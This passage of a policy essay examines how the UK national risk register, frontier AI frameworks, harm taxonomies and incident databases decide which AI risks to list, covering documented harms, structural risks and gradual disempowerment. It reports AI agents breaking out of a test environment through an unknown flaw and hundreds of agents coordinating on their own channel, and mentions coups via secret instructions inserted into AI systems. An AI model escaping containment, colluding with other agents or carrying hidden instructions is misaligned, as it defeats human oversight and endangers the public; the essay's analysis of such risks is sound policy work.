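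Emergency planners can defend this arrangement because a second entry for AI-assisted attacks would duplicate the first. A water company has to restore its control systems whether a person or a model found the flaw in them. In *Cyber chief*, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, makes the headline forecast that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, which is also the register's window for malicious risks. Planners can account for this forecast by raising the likelihood of the entries they already have.

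Officials also remove entries, which helps keep the list useful. The 2026 edition no longer includes disruption to Russian gas supplies, because Britain now relies on them less.

### Digital resilience failure

The register's new entry for digital resilience failure may be its closest thing to an AI emergency. Officials drew on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, which involved the security company CrowdStrike. In the scenario Infosecurity Magazine describes, communications, emergency services, transport, border control, finance and broadcasting shut down, and smartphones fail on a large scale. If many public services came to depend on the same AI model, its failure could have much the same result.

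Infosecurity Magazine reports that officials put the likelihood of an outage anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. They still included it in the risk register, which weakens the argument that an AI accident is too uncertain to include, although an outage at least has a recent precedent.

The entry covers a sudden system failure, but a country's growing dependence on a few suppliers over many years is a separate problem. A guest commentator for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, argues that Britain still thinks of critical infrastructure mainly as utilities and physical assets, so officials can miss the danger in shared digital services such as Cloudflare, where one fault can take down a large part of the internet. In April 2026, Berry and three other MPs wrote to the chairs of two parliamentary committees and a minister, the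 Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster. They called for the national risk register to include certain risks from Britain's lack of digital sovereignty, meaning its limited control over the digital services it uses (Berry, 2026, *Calling for changes to the national risk register*).

A planner could reply that dependence is a chronic risk and belongs in the other document, which already covers reliance on global supply chains. This is reasonable if someone connects the two documents.

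### Connecting chronic risks to acute ones

Whenever government officials update the register, each risk owner must provide evidence of how chronic risks appear in acute events, interact with them and make them worse. The guide names AI as one of the chronic risks they must consider. For example, the department responsible for a cyberattack entry has to consider whether AI lets less skilled people carry out the attack. The department responsible for pandemics would presumably have to consider whether AI could help someone make a pathogen.

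This is a good rule, and it addresses much of the complaint that the register ignores AI, but it can only improve existing entries. A department responsible for flood risk can report how AI affects floods, whereas an accident caused by AI agents has no entry, so no department has to provide evidence about it.

The rule could also lead the government to treat one large change as many small ones. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) cites a warning by the head of MI5 that AI is "supercharging" risks from cyberattacks to biological weapons. If AI raised ten risks at once, ten departments might each make a modest adjustment, and the government could still underestimate the combined increase.

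The committee's main criticism of British planning concerns the same weakness, that most plans deal with a single emergency, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, and leave out several that happen together or set one another off. It also found dozens of committees, strategies and frameworks on resilience, most of them unconnected. The criticism is slightly too broad, because the guide describes how a power failure could disrupt water and transport, and advises businesses to check that their plans would work if both power and water failed. Still, advice to businesses is a weak substitute for a joint plan across departments.

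### Loss of control and the separate AI register

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition of the national register would include scenarios for loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied on 25 February, in *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), that officials keep the register under review so that it contains the most appropriate scenarios for emergency planning, and that the 2025 edition referred to AI as a chronic risk. He did not say yes or no, but added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which covered the "full spectrum" of AI risks to Britain, including loss of control.

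By the test for blind spots, loss of control was a deliberate exclusion, because officials knew about it and had assigned it to another process. This is much better than the situation before Covid-19, when nobody was responsible for a pandemic coronavirus.

Caution was also reasonable. The House of Lords Library notes that the likelihood and impact of loss of control are uncertain. It quotes Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, who said in October 2025 that autonomous AI systems might evade human control, but insisted that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

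However, the two registers serve different purposes. A hospital or a local forum can plan from the national register because the government publishes it. Jarvis described the scope of the AI register but gave no scenarios, scores or plans from it, and did not say who could see it. The government may have good reasons to keep parts of it private. In the foreword to the 2023 national register, it said it had withheld some information for national security or commercial reasons. But responders cannot prepare for a scenario they have never seen, which is a serious drawback if risks are listed to help them prepare.

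The department that kept the AI register was also disbanded in July 2026, less than five months after Jarvis's answer (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). By September, the AI minister worked across the Cabinet Office and a new department for business, innovation, science and trade (House of Commons, 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*). Narayan's long statement to Parliament that month, on AI incidents and the government's response to them, does not mention the AI register. Officials may have transferred it quietly. But loss of control was missing from the national register, so the case that somebody was responsible for that risk rested largely on the AI register, and ministers should say who now keeps it.

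### Preparing for an AI emergency without an entry

By autumn 2026 the government was preparing for sudden AI emergencies anyway. Narayan's statement followed a summer in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) took serious actions their operators did not intend. In one case an agent used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents set up their own channel and coordinated for several days.

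Narayan emphasised that all the incidents arose in testing or development, sometimes after staff had deliberately reduced safeguards, and that existing security practices would almost certainly have prevented them. Even so, the government committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build a capability for responding to AI agent incidents.

On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the NCSC and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, are working out how to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. Officials are also considering how organisations could report near misses. The Cabinet Office's reason is that a major incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle.

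The emergency planners' distinction between acute and chronic risks still works, but AI is too broad to fit in just one category. The gradual loss of certain jobs is a chronic risk, whereas an agent breaking into a hospital's computers one afternoon is an acute one. The government could keep AI in the analysis of chronic risks and still give the hospital attack its own entry in the risk register.

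One might object that an entry would add little. The government prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services, and keeps stockpiles and expert teams to deal with them whatever the cause. If AI agents shut down a water company, people would need the same tankers and bottled water as after any other failure.

This is convincing for relief work, but much less so for stopping the incident. Responders would need to know who can order a developer to switch off a model, how to find any copies still running, and whom to call if the computers are abroad. A plan for delivering water covers none of this. According to the October announcement, governments will need new expertise and capabilities. Britain's pandemic plans had a similar gap before Covid-19.

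Officials already know how to write such an entry. A document published by UK Parliament includes the scenario for the cyberattack on police systems, written before the risk appeared in the public register. The scenario begins with a significant attack on critical policing systems that rapidly affects every force in the country, or a critical number in one region. An AI scenario could take the same form. AI agents might leave a developer's test environment, enter the systems of a company that supplies hospitals, and keep operating there for several days before anyone noticed. A lead department would then have to explain what it would do in the first hour.

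An entry's likelihood score might suggest more knowledge than anybody has, and planners might prepare for its one scenario and neglect others, as they did with influenza. Officials could reduce both risks by publishing the range of their estimates and writing more than one scenario. On balance, the government should add an entry, because it is already spending money on the response and a public scenario would let hospitals, utilities and local forums prepare too.

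The emergency planners' rule can also cover slow problems if officials identify the moment when somebody has to respond. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* includes the failure of a major provider of adult social care and the insolvency of companies that supply critical public services. Both may follow years of financial decline, but the day the company closes is an emergency. The 2026 entry on democracy applies the rule even more loosely. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it includes the "deterioration of the online information space", which has no obvious starting date.

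Some harms never become sudden emergencies. If a computer program unfairly rejects job applicants for ten years, each of them loses something, but there may never be a day when anyone calls the emergency services.

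## The case for starting from harms already happening

Many AI ethics researchers and civil society groups would put those job applicants at the top of the list. They think an institution should consider documented harms, and the people who bear them, before it turns to forecasts. The disagreement became public in March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. Some of the letter's critics replied in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do. Margaret Mitchell, who once oversaw ethical AI research at Google, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

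A documented harm has victims and evidence, and often a company that could have acted differently. A forecast of catastrophe is much harder to check, so a company that ranks risks by how severe they might become has some freedom to pick the ones that suit it. Pownall and Kanayama both work with AIAAC, a public repository of incidents involving AI and algorithms. In *Risks vs. Harms* (2025), they argue that talk of risk lets companies deflect accountability for damage they have already done, because a company can discuss a speculative danger without changing any of its products.

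The charge doesn't fit everything companies do. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks was about a future danger, but it led the company to pause work on Astra. Still, decent evidence suggests that companies are selective about ordinary harms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored each from 0 to 3 for detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. Some of that gap comes from the method, since the paper searched for outside studies subject by subject, and a study of bias will naturally have more detail on bias than a general report on a new model.

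The trend over time is harder to explain away. Developers had shown they could report environmental costs, but their reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Reporting on bias also declined, then partially recovered among models from the third quarter of 2025. To find out why, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from model developers. One, at a for-profit company, described bias as "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and said evaluations often run only if they help adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Another thought companies left out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Offensive content got the most attention, which interviewees linked to companies' fear for their reputations. Ten interviews can't represent a whole industry, but these people had little reason to make developers look worse.

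Commercial motives are probably only part of the explanation. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found that only 4% of papers from five leading AI companies dealt with high-stakes problems of models in use, such as persuasion, misinformation or medical advice, compared with 6% of papers from six leading American universities. Academics have no product to protect, but they lack access to the logs that show how people use AI products.

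### Taxonomies built around harm

Researchers have built taxonomies on this view since at least 2022. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues began *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (2022) with workshops at the AI company DeepMind, then checked for gaps against the research literature. They identified 21 risks in six areas. They labelled a risk "observed" if there was already evidence of it in language models, and "anticipated" if there was no evidence yet but it seemed likely enough to deserve attention. They left out harms that arise while a model is being trained, such as poor working conditions for data labellers, and referred readers elsewhere for superintelligence. Their taxonomy became the starting framework for *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large compilation of published AI risks from MIT.

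Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks. "Sociotechnical" means that the harm comes from a system together with the society around it. They found five types:

- Representational harms demean, stereotype or erase a group. In one study, searches for names associated with Black people brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrest".
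- Allocative harms deprive people of money or opportunities, as happens to the rejected job applicants.
- Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some groups, such as a speech recogniser that struggles with certain accents.
- Interpersonal harms damage relations between people, for example through online stalking.
- Social system harms affect society as a whole, for example by increasing inequality.

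Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) took what they call an "outside-in" approach in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. More than 25 volunteers drew on over 1,500 incidents and issues in the AIAAIC repository, along with earlier taxonomies, to sort harms into nine types with 69 subcategories. Of the eight other taxonomies compared with this one, only three covered loss of autonomy and only three covered environmental damage.

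| Scheme | What it sorts | Main categories | What gets an entry on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Capabilities of a model | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; self-improvement | Meeting five criteria, including severity and measurability |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Risks from language models | Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards; misinformation; malicious uses; human-computer interaction; environmental and socioeconomic harms | Evidence in existing models, or a good reason to expect it |
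| Shelby and colleagues | Harms from algorithmic systems | Representational; allocative; quality-of-service; interpersonal; social system | A description in the research literature |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Harms from AI, algorithms and automation | Autonomy; physical; psychological; reputational; financial and business; human rights and civil liberties; societal and cultural; political and economic; environmental | Recorded incidents, earlier taxonomies and expert advice |

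OpenAI's categories describe what a model can do, while the other three schemes mostly describe what people lose. A cyberattack on a hospital falls under one of OpenAI's categories, but Abercrombie and colleagues could classify it as a physical, a financial and a psychological harm. A fake pornographic video of a student clearly fits their scheme but has no place in OpenAI's. Harm taxonomies can also cover systems that work as designed, such as a hiring program that does what its designers asked but treats applicants unfairly. Raji and Dobbe (2024) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that AI safety researchers have mainly worried about systems that depart from their designers' intentions.

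The disadvantage is that a list of losses gives an engineer little to test, since it is hard to set a threshold for a harm like alienation. Newer work tries to fix this by connecting each harm to what went wrong. For example, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children and pairs harms with failures such as misuse, leaked data or inadequate oversight. The pairs show only that a harm and a failure occurred together, but they suggest where a company should look first. Some companies also include this kind of harm in their frontier frameworks, as NVIDIA and Cohere did with discrimination, so the two approaches are compatible.

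### What developers and researchers expect, and what gets recorded

If institutions are to start from documented harm, it matters whether experts already worry about the right things. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, tested this with model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's uses and limits. They built their catalogue in four steps:

1. In July 2024 they collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face and found sections on risks or limitations in 64,116 of them.
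2. They removed copies, which left 2,672 cards with unique text. In almost 53,000 cases the developer had simply kept the default template.
3. They used the language model GPT-4o to extract individual risks and sort them into seven categories. It sorted each risk three times, and they kept the answers that came up at least twice. These agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of 50.
4. They went through the sorted risks by hand and merged similar ones, which cut the total from 3,588 to 2,863.

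They then compared the developers' risks with 967 risks from the MIT repository, which represent researchers' concerns, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | (see below) | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | (see below) | 24% |
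| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The first two categories make up the remaining 40% or so of researchers' risks. Developers concentrate on faults they can see while building a model, while researchers pay much more attention to effects on society. Judging by recorded incidents, both groups pay too little attention to deliberate misuse. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of those incidents.

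Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot among experts. That is too strong for researchers, who give malicious use a smaller share of their list but still devote 17% to it. The gap is much larger for developers, but their percentages include copied text, so one popular model card can count many times. Also, many of the developers on Hugging Face are individuals, who may have little in common with OpenAI or Google.

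The figures complicate both sides' arguments. Bias is one of the harms that critics of the companies mention most, but it is also the one developers write about most, at least on Hugging Face. Companies that emphasise misuse can cite the incidents, but most reported misuse is fraud and fakery, which falls far below the severity that frontier frameworks require.

### Harm to people who never used the system

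In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied who is harmed by generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They collected all 499 incidents involving these systems from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. Two researchers read each one and recorded up to two harms, up to two groups who suffered them, and every failure that contributed.

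Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system. The largest category was loss of autonomy, with 178 cases, including impersonation and the unauthorised use of someone's work or likeness. All but one of these cases harmed a person or organisation other than the user. Malicious use was the most common failure and contributed to 198 incidents. Criminals impersonated executives to defraud their companies, and people made pornographic images of women and teenagers without their knowledge. Some harm was less deliberate, as when several magazines closed their online submission pages because editors could not keep up with poor AI-written stories.

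This is probably the best evidence for starting with the people who bear the harm. A company hears from its customers and loses money if they leave. A woman shown in a fake video may have no account to cancel, and the man who made it has no reason to complain because he got what he wanted. Li and colleagues also found that the failure most often associated with harm to users was a model stating falsehoods as fact, which developers can test for before release. Harm to everyone else came mostly from how people used the system, so tests of the model alone will miss much of it.

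The finding may not hold for AI in general. Velázquez and colleagues had earlier analyzed 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found that most harm fell on the person dealing directly with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which makes it easy to produce fakes of other people. That is plausible, but some of the difference could come from the method, because Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify their incidents, while Li and colleagues read theirs by hand. Li and colleagues also assumed the worst when a report was unclear. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have her dog put down, they treated the advice as wrong without knowing whether it was.

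### What incident databases miss

Both databases rely heavily on the press, and journalists prefer some stories to others. Li and colleagues expect deepfakes to be over-represented because they are sensational and easy to understand. A student or employee who secretly relies on a chatbot is unlikely to make the news, and so are the job applicants, who may never learn that a program rejected them. Li and colleagues recorded a lost opportunity only once in 499 incidents, although their study would exclude many hiring programs because they are not generative.

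Defenders of the databases reply that companies could supply much better records. Abercrombie and colleagues note that developers have little incentive to report harm when doing so could bring lawsuits or bad publicity. Strauss and colleagues, who call the existing databases "piecemeal", want outside researchers to have access to data on how people use deployed models, with legal protection for companies that provide it. Li and colleagues see promise in a confidential repository being developed by MITRE, an American research organisation. Aviation already learns from incident records. These are good proposals, but until somebody carries them out, an institution that ranks harms by counting incidents will partly rank them by how newsworthy they are.

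A more basic objection is that a database of past harms cannot include harms that have not happened yet. Britain had one confirmed case of SARS before Covid-19, so officials who ranked diseases by the harm they had already done there would have put coronaviruses near the bottom. Similarly, Rao and colleagues found that AI systems pursuing their own goals accounted for less than 1% of the harms recorded by January 2025. Yet after the AI agent incidents of summer 2026, the British government began funding a way to respond to further incidents.

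Few people who hold this view want to ignore the future. Weidinger and colleagues included anticipated risks from the start, and the taxonomy of Abercrombie and colleagues lets people mark a harm as potential if an incident suggests it is reasonably likely. Pownall and Kanayama support long-term research on existential risks so long as it does not overshadow urgent problems. Past disasters can also help people prevent new kinds of accident, because organisations tend to fail in familiar ways. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recommends senior safety posts, rewards for staff who criticise, and honest reviews after near misses. A company could adopt all of these measures without predicting anything. They would be less useful to a hospital that needs to know what to prepare for, so it would still need the emergency planners' scenarios.

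This view has the most trouble with harms that build up slowly, even when they are already under way. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition requires it to be sudden. Li and colleagues recorded job loss once and environmental harm twice among their 499 incidents. They argue that existing harms deserve attention partly because they can accumulate into more severe ones, but they chose not to speculate about long-term effects when classifying incidents. The research literature can fill some of the gap. For example, Shelby and colleagues include social system harms in their taxonomy. But they warn that their sources leave out community advocacy and lean towards European worldviews, and that any taxonomy can divert attention from harms outside it.

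An illustrator can sue today if a company trains a model on her drawings without permission, and her case may well appear in an incident database. If illustration gradually stops being a way to earn a living, the evidence will appear in years of employment figures rather than in an incident report.

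## The case for counting slow and structural risks

Illustrators could lose their living without anyone breaking a law or any AI system malfunctioning. People who hold the fourth view think institutions overlook this kind of structural risk because they sort AI risks into misuse, where somebody does wrong, and accidents, where a system fails. A structural risk may have no culprit and no moment of failure, so officials who use only those two categories can't classify it.

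### A workshop on bad actors

In February 2017 Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, from research centres in Oxford and Cambridge, chaired a two-day workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Participants heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then discussed possible attacks and defences. On the second day a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and practical, to focus the written report. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) combines notes from the workshop with later research.

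The workshop's title had already narrowed the subject. The report considers only cases in which a person or organisation uses AI, or breaks into an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. It leaves out indirect threats such as mass unemployment, and dangers that arise when people without malicious intent react to one another, for example when competing developers cut corners on safety. Brundage and colleagues call these threats "real, important, and urgent" but beyond the report's scope.

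The exclusion was deliberate and reasonable for a single report. According to the report, earlier work had paid more attention to unintentional harms, such as biased algorithms, than to deliberate attacks. But the report left the excluded threats to further study without naming anyone to do it.

Allan Dafoe, who attended the workshop and co-wrote the report, took up the subject a year later in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that the categories of misuse and accident draw attention to the last step before a harm, when the causes may lie much further back. Their main example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped to cause the war. Historians still debate that interpretation, but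 the railways fit neither category, because nobody misused them and the trains ran as intended.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest considering what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. If a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have made the harm much less likely, the usual categories work well. If the danger would have stayed about the same, the cause is probably structural. They compare this with an avalanche, where it may be more useful to find out why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

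AI can change the conditions under which people make decisions. If it helped one nuclear power track another's submarines and missiles, the second country might strike early in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to retaliate. AI would have raised the risk of war even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

Structural pressures can also make AI more dangerous. When a self-driving Uber car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brakes to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched those brakes off. The engineers worried that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

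The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, which makes it hard to treat structural risk as a separate category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes that such a category would have vague boundaries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risk a perspective to use alongside misuse and accidents. But institutions tend to divide work by category, and the *International AI Safety Report* now has a third category, for systemic risks. The addition is an improvement if the people responsible for accidents still examine the commercial pressures behind them.

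### How smaller harms might add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways that AI could cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system, far more capable than people, pursues a harmful goal and quickly overwhelms every part of society. On the accumulative hypothesis, many less powerful systems do the damage over years, in four steps:

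1. Different AI systems cause local harm, such as convincing fake news, insecure household devices or job losses.
2. The harm spreads to connected parts of society. For example, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.
3. The effects reinforce one another, and society gets worse at recovering from each new shock.
4. A shock that a healthier society could have survived causes a collapse.

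Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake content has made rational public debate difficult. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets crash, and people who have stopped trusting the news are hard to reassure. Governments are too busy with unrest at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

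Emergency planners already prepare for sudden events such as a cyberattack on a power grid, but a plan written for today's society may be inadequate if trust and financial stability have declined by the time of the attack. Kasirzadeh's argument is therefore partly a reason to keep revising the planners' scenarios.

The scenario is a thought experiment, and it is weakest on the final collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites the global disruption from Covid-19. The pandemic shows how far a shock can spread, but societies recovered from it. The case for a severe and lasting catastrophe seems stronger than the case for a permanent one.

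### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a slow catastrophe that needs no final shock. In the summary by Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, AI becomes more capable than human experts in many connected fields, and people lose influence over the economy, culture and politics:

- In the economy, companies replace workers and then the people who make decisions.
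- In culture, AI produces much of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses.
- In politics, an efficient AI-run bureaucracy governs without democratic participation.

Competition gives managers a reason to automate even if they dislike the trend, because a company that keeps human managers may lose business to one that replaces them with AI. As the economy and the state come to need people less, people have less power to make either serve their interests. For example, if a government got most of its revenue from automated companies, a general strike would barely affect its income, so it would have less reason to listen to the strikers.

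*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a possible end state in which humans are numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. For disempowerment to count as permanent, people must have lost that influence and have no realistic way to get it back. The second condition is important because dependence alone is common and often harmless. A city that relies on software to schedule its buses has not lost control if its staff can change the timetable or replace the software.

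### Concentration of power

The gradual disempowerment argument is about humanity as a whole losing influence, but AI could also give some people far too much of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns of automated armies and bureaucracies loyal to whoever controls them. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse. If AI systems replaced them, a small group might take over by inserting secret instructions into the systems or hacking them.

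The same work also describes a purely economic route, which depends on growth continuing to accelerate. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one of them a year ahead. If the economy doubles every eight years, the leader is about 9% richer. If the doubling time later falls to one year, the same one-year lead makes it twice as rich. The leader does not have to cheat, or even grow faster than the follower does at the same stage. The argument also assumes that the follower cannot catch up by copying.

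*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) focuses on investment. Large funds and companies do not always outperform small ones, but the paper argues that AI will favour large pools of capital by making information easier to profit from and capital more important to the economy. Investors might then earn most by pooling their money and letting a few people or AI systems decide how to use it. The higher returns would attract more money to the same pools.

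An institution could list a coup under misuse because it has obvious culprits, but the two economic routes can happen without any. Taxonomies can also blur the difference between power and wealth. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, puts concentrated power and the unfair distribution of benefits under one heading. But a country could share its income fairly and still let a handful of people make all the decisions.

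### Thirteen categories from 86 papers

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) compiled the large-scale risks that academics had already described. It built the list in four steps:

1. Three researchers tried two sets of search terms in academic databases and kept the set that found more relevant work, about 25% of results compared with 13%.
2. The full search returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 once they had removed duplicates.
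3. Each researcher screened every title and abstract. They settled disagreements by discussion, which left 112 documents, and a closer check reduced these to 86.
4. They reviewed the 86 quickly, noted the risks and their causes, and grouped them using definitions and examples from the European Union's AI Act.

The review lists 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare. It also lists 50 sources of risk, meaning conditions that contribute to these harms, such as the difficulty of noticing harm, the cumulative effects of many uses of AI, and unclear responsibility.

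The review is good evidence that academics have named these risks, but not that the risks are likely, because its scope deliberately excluded their plausibility. The categories were also provisional, and a more thorough reading of the papers was still under way.

The list also depended on the search terms. The researchers looked for phrases such as "existential risk" and "societal harm", so they could have missed an economist's paper on AI and wages that used different language. The categories describe large risks, but some, such as war, could be sudden.

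The word "systemic" causes further confusion. In finance it usually means that connected failures could bring down the whole system. In the AI Act it means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, a definition that might exclude harm from many ordinary programs acting together. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that different disciplines can legitimately model systemic risks in incompatible ways, and that regulators have no principled method for choosing between these approaches. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI reduces the Act's broad definition to four named risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

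### The rules that keep slow risks off the list

Slow and structural risks fail several common inclusion rules at once.

| Inclusion rule | Where institutions use it | Why these risks tend to fail |
|---|---|---|
| A single event | Incident databases and national risk registers | Many small changes may cause the harm, with no incident to record |
| An identifiable model | Frontier frameworks | Models from many companies may contribute, so removing one changes little |
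| A measurable capability | Frontier frameworks | The harm depends on how many people use AI and what it replaces, as well as on what it can do |
| A sudden onset | National risk registers, which leave chronic risks to a separate analysis | The harm may build up for years |

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) explains how harm can develop through repeated conversations between people and AI even though no single conversation clearly breaks a rule. A company that checks conversations one at a time could approve all of them.

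The rule about capabilities may be the hardest to relax. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that companies mostly use a model's capabilities as a substitute for estimates of how likely and severe a harm is. This works fairly well for cyberattacks. But a model that writes competent legal advice has the same capability whether a hundred people use it or a hundred million, and it could transform the legal profession only in the second case.

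Permanent disempowerment would meet OpenAI's criterion that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, even if it happened slowly, because it would be irremediable by definition. It would still probably fail OpenAI's tests for measurability and severity.

Threat modelling, the usual method of analysis, can also exclude these risks. The term implies that somebody is making a threat, as Chin (2025) points out in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. Chin prefers "risk pathway modelling" and applies it to gradual loss of control as well as to the sudden kind that companies usually test for. Better pathway modelling may not be enough, according to *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), which argues that regulators wrongly assume both that they can list harms in advance and that causes will stay stable, even though people and companies keep adapting to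 AI and to the rules on it.

Specialists still exclude structural risks on purpose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside audits of leading AI companies, but states that structural risks "are not a design target of our risk list". Its examples are the gradual loss of skills, economic transformation, and a society so reliant on AI that power cuts do more damage. It does not oppose auditing such risks, and it covers some harms that can develop slowly, such as emotional dependence on AI. An auditor can examine a company's security much more easily than the company's share of responsibility for an economy-wide change. The exclusion is therefore sensible for an audit, but another institution has to cover what the auditors leave out.

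### Whether anyone can test the claims

Critics object that these claims are so broad that almost any bad news could seem to confirm them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that AI's effects on work, education and equality are diffuse and hard to study or forecast. In November, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rated the current harm from structural risks as limited, compared with substantial harm from crime and false information. That rating may be too low because it draws partly on incident records, which capture slow harms poorly, but missing records are not evidence that the harm exists.

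Jedlička objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas real societies also protest, organise and change course. This is a strong criticism of any claim that decline is inevitable. It is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, although in her account their resistance leads to more surveillance. Jedlička still expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

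*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people could deal with the problems as they emerge. It also offers a guess that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If that guess is roughly right, an institution with limited staff should put the other two first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says people might not notice small losses of control until they had already ceded authority, which is a reason not to wait. But it also says the concept still needs a formal definition, even for military systems alone.

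Researchers have begun to measure parts of the problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for signs that a conversation could lead a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill did not by itself count as disempowerment, so someone who uses satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars would not qualify.

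The most common severe problem, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the mix of users giving ratings may have changed. Users rated the conversations with this potential more favorably than average. A company can act on this finding, because a model trained to win immediate approval may learn to encourage dependence.

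The study measures individuals, and privacy limits restricted it to single conversations, so it cannot show whether people are losing influence over governments or markets. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) tries to model institutions directly, and assumes that they lose 8% of their capacity each year. By itself, that rate would halve an institution's capacity in eight or nine years. But the figure comes from studies of other subjects, such as knowledge lost during outsourcing, and the paper also considers rates from 3% to 15%. Halving would take about 23 years at the lowest rate and less than five at the highest. The model can help people think through the problem, but governments cannot yet use it to work out how much time they have.

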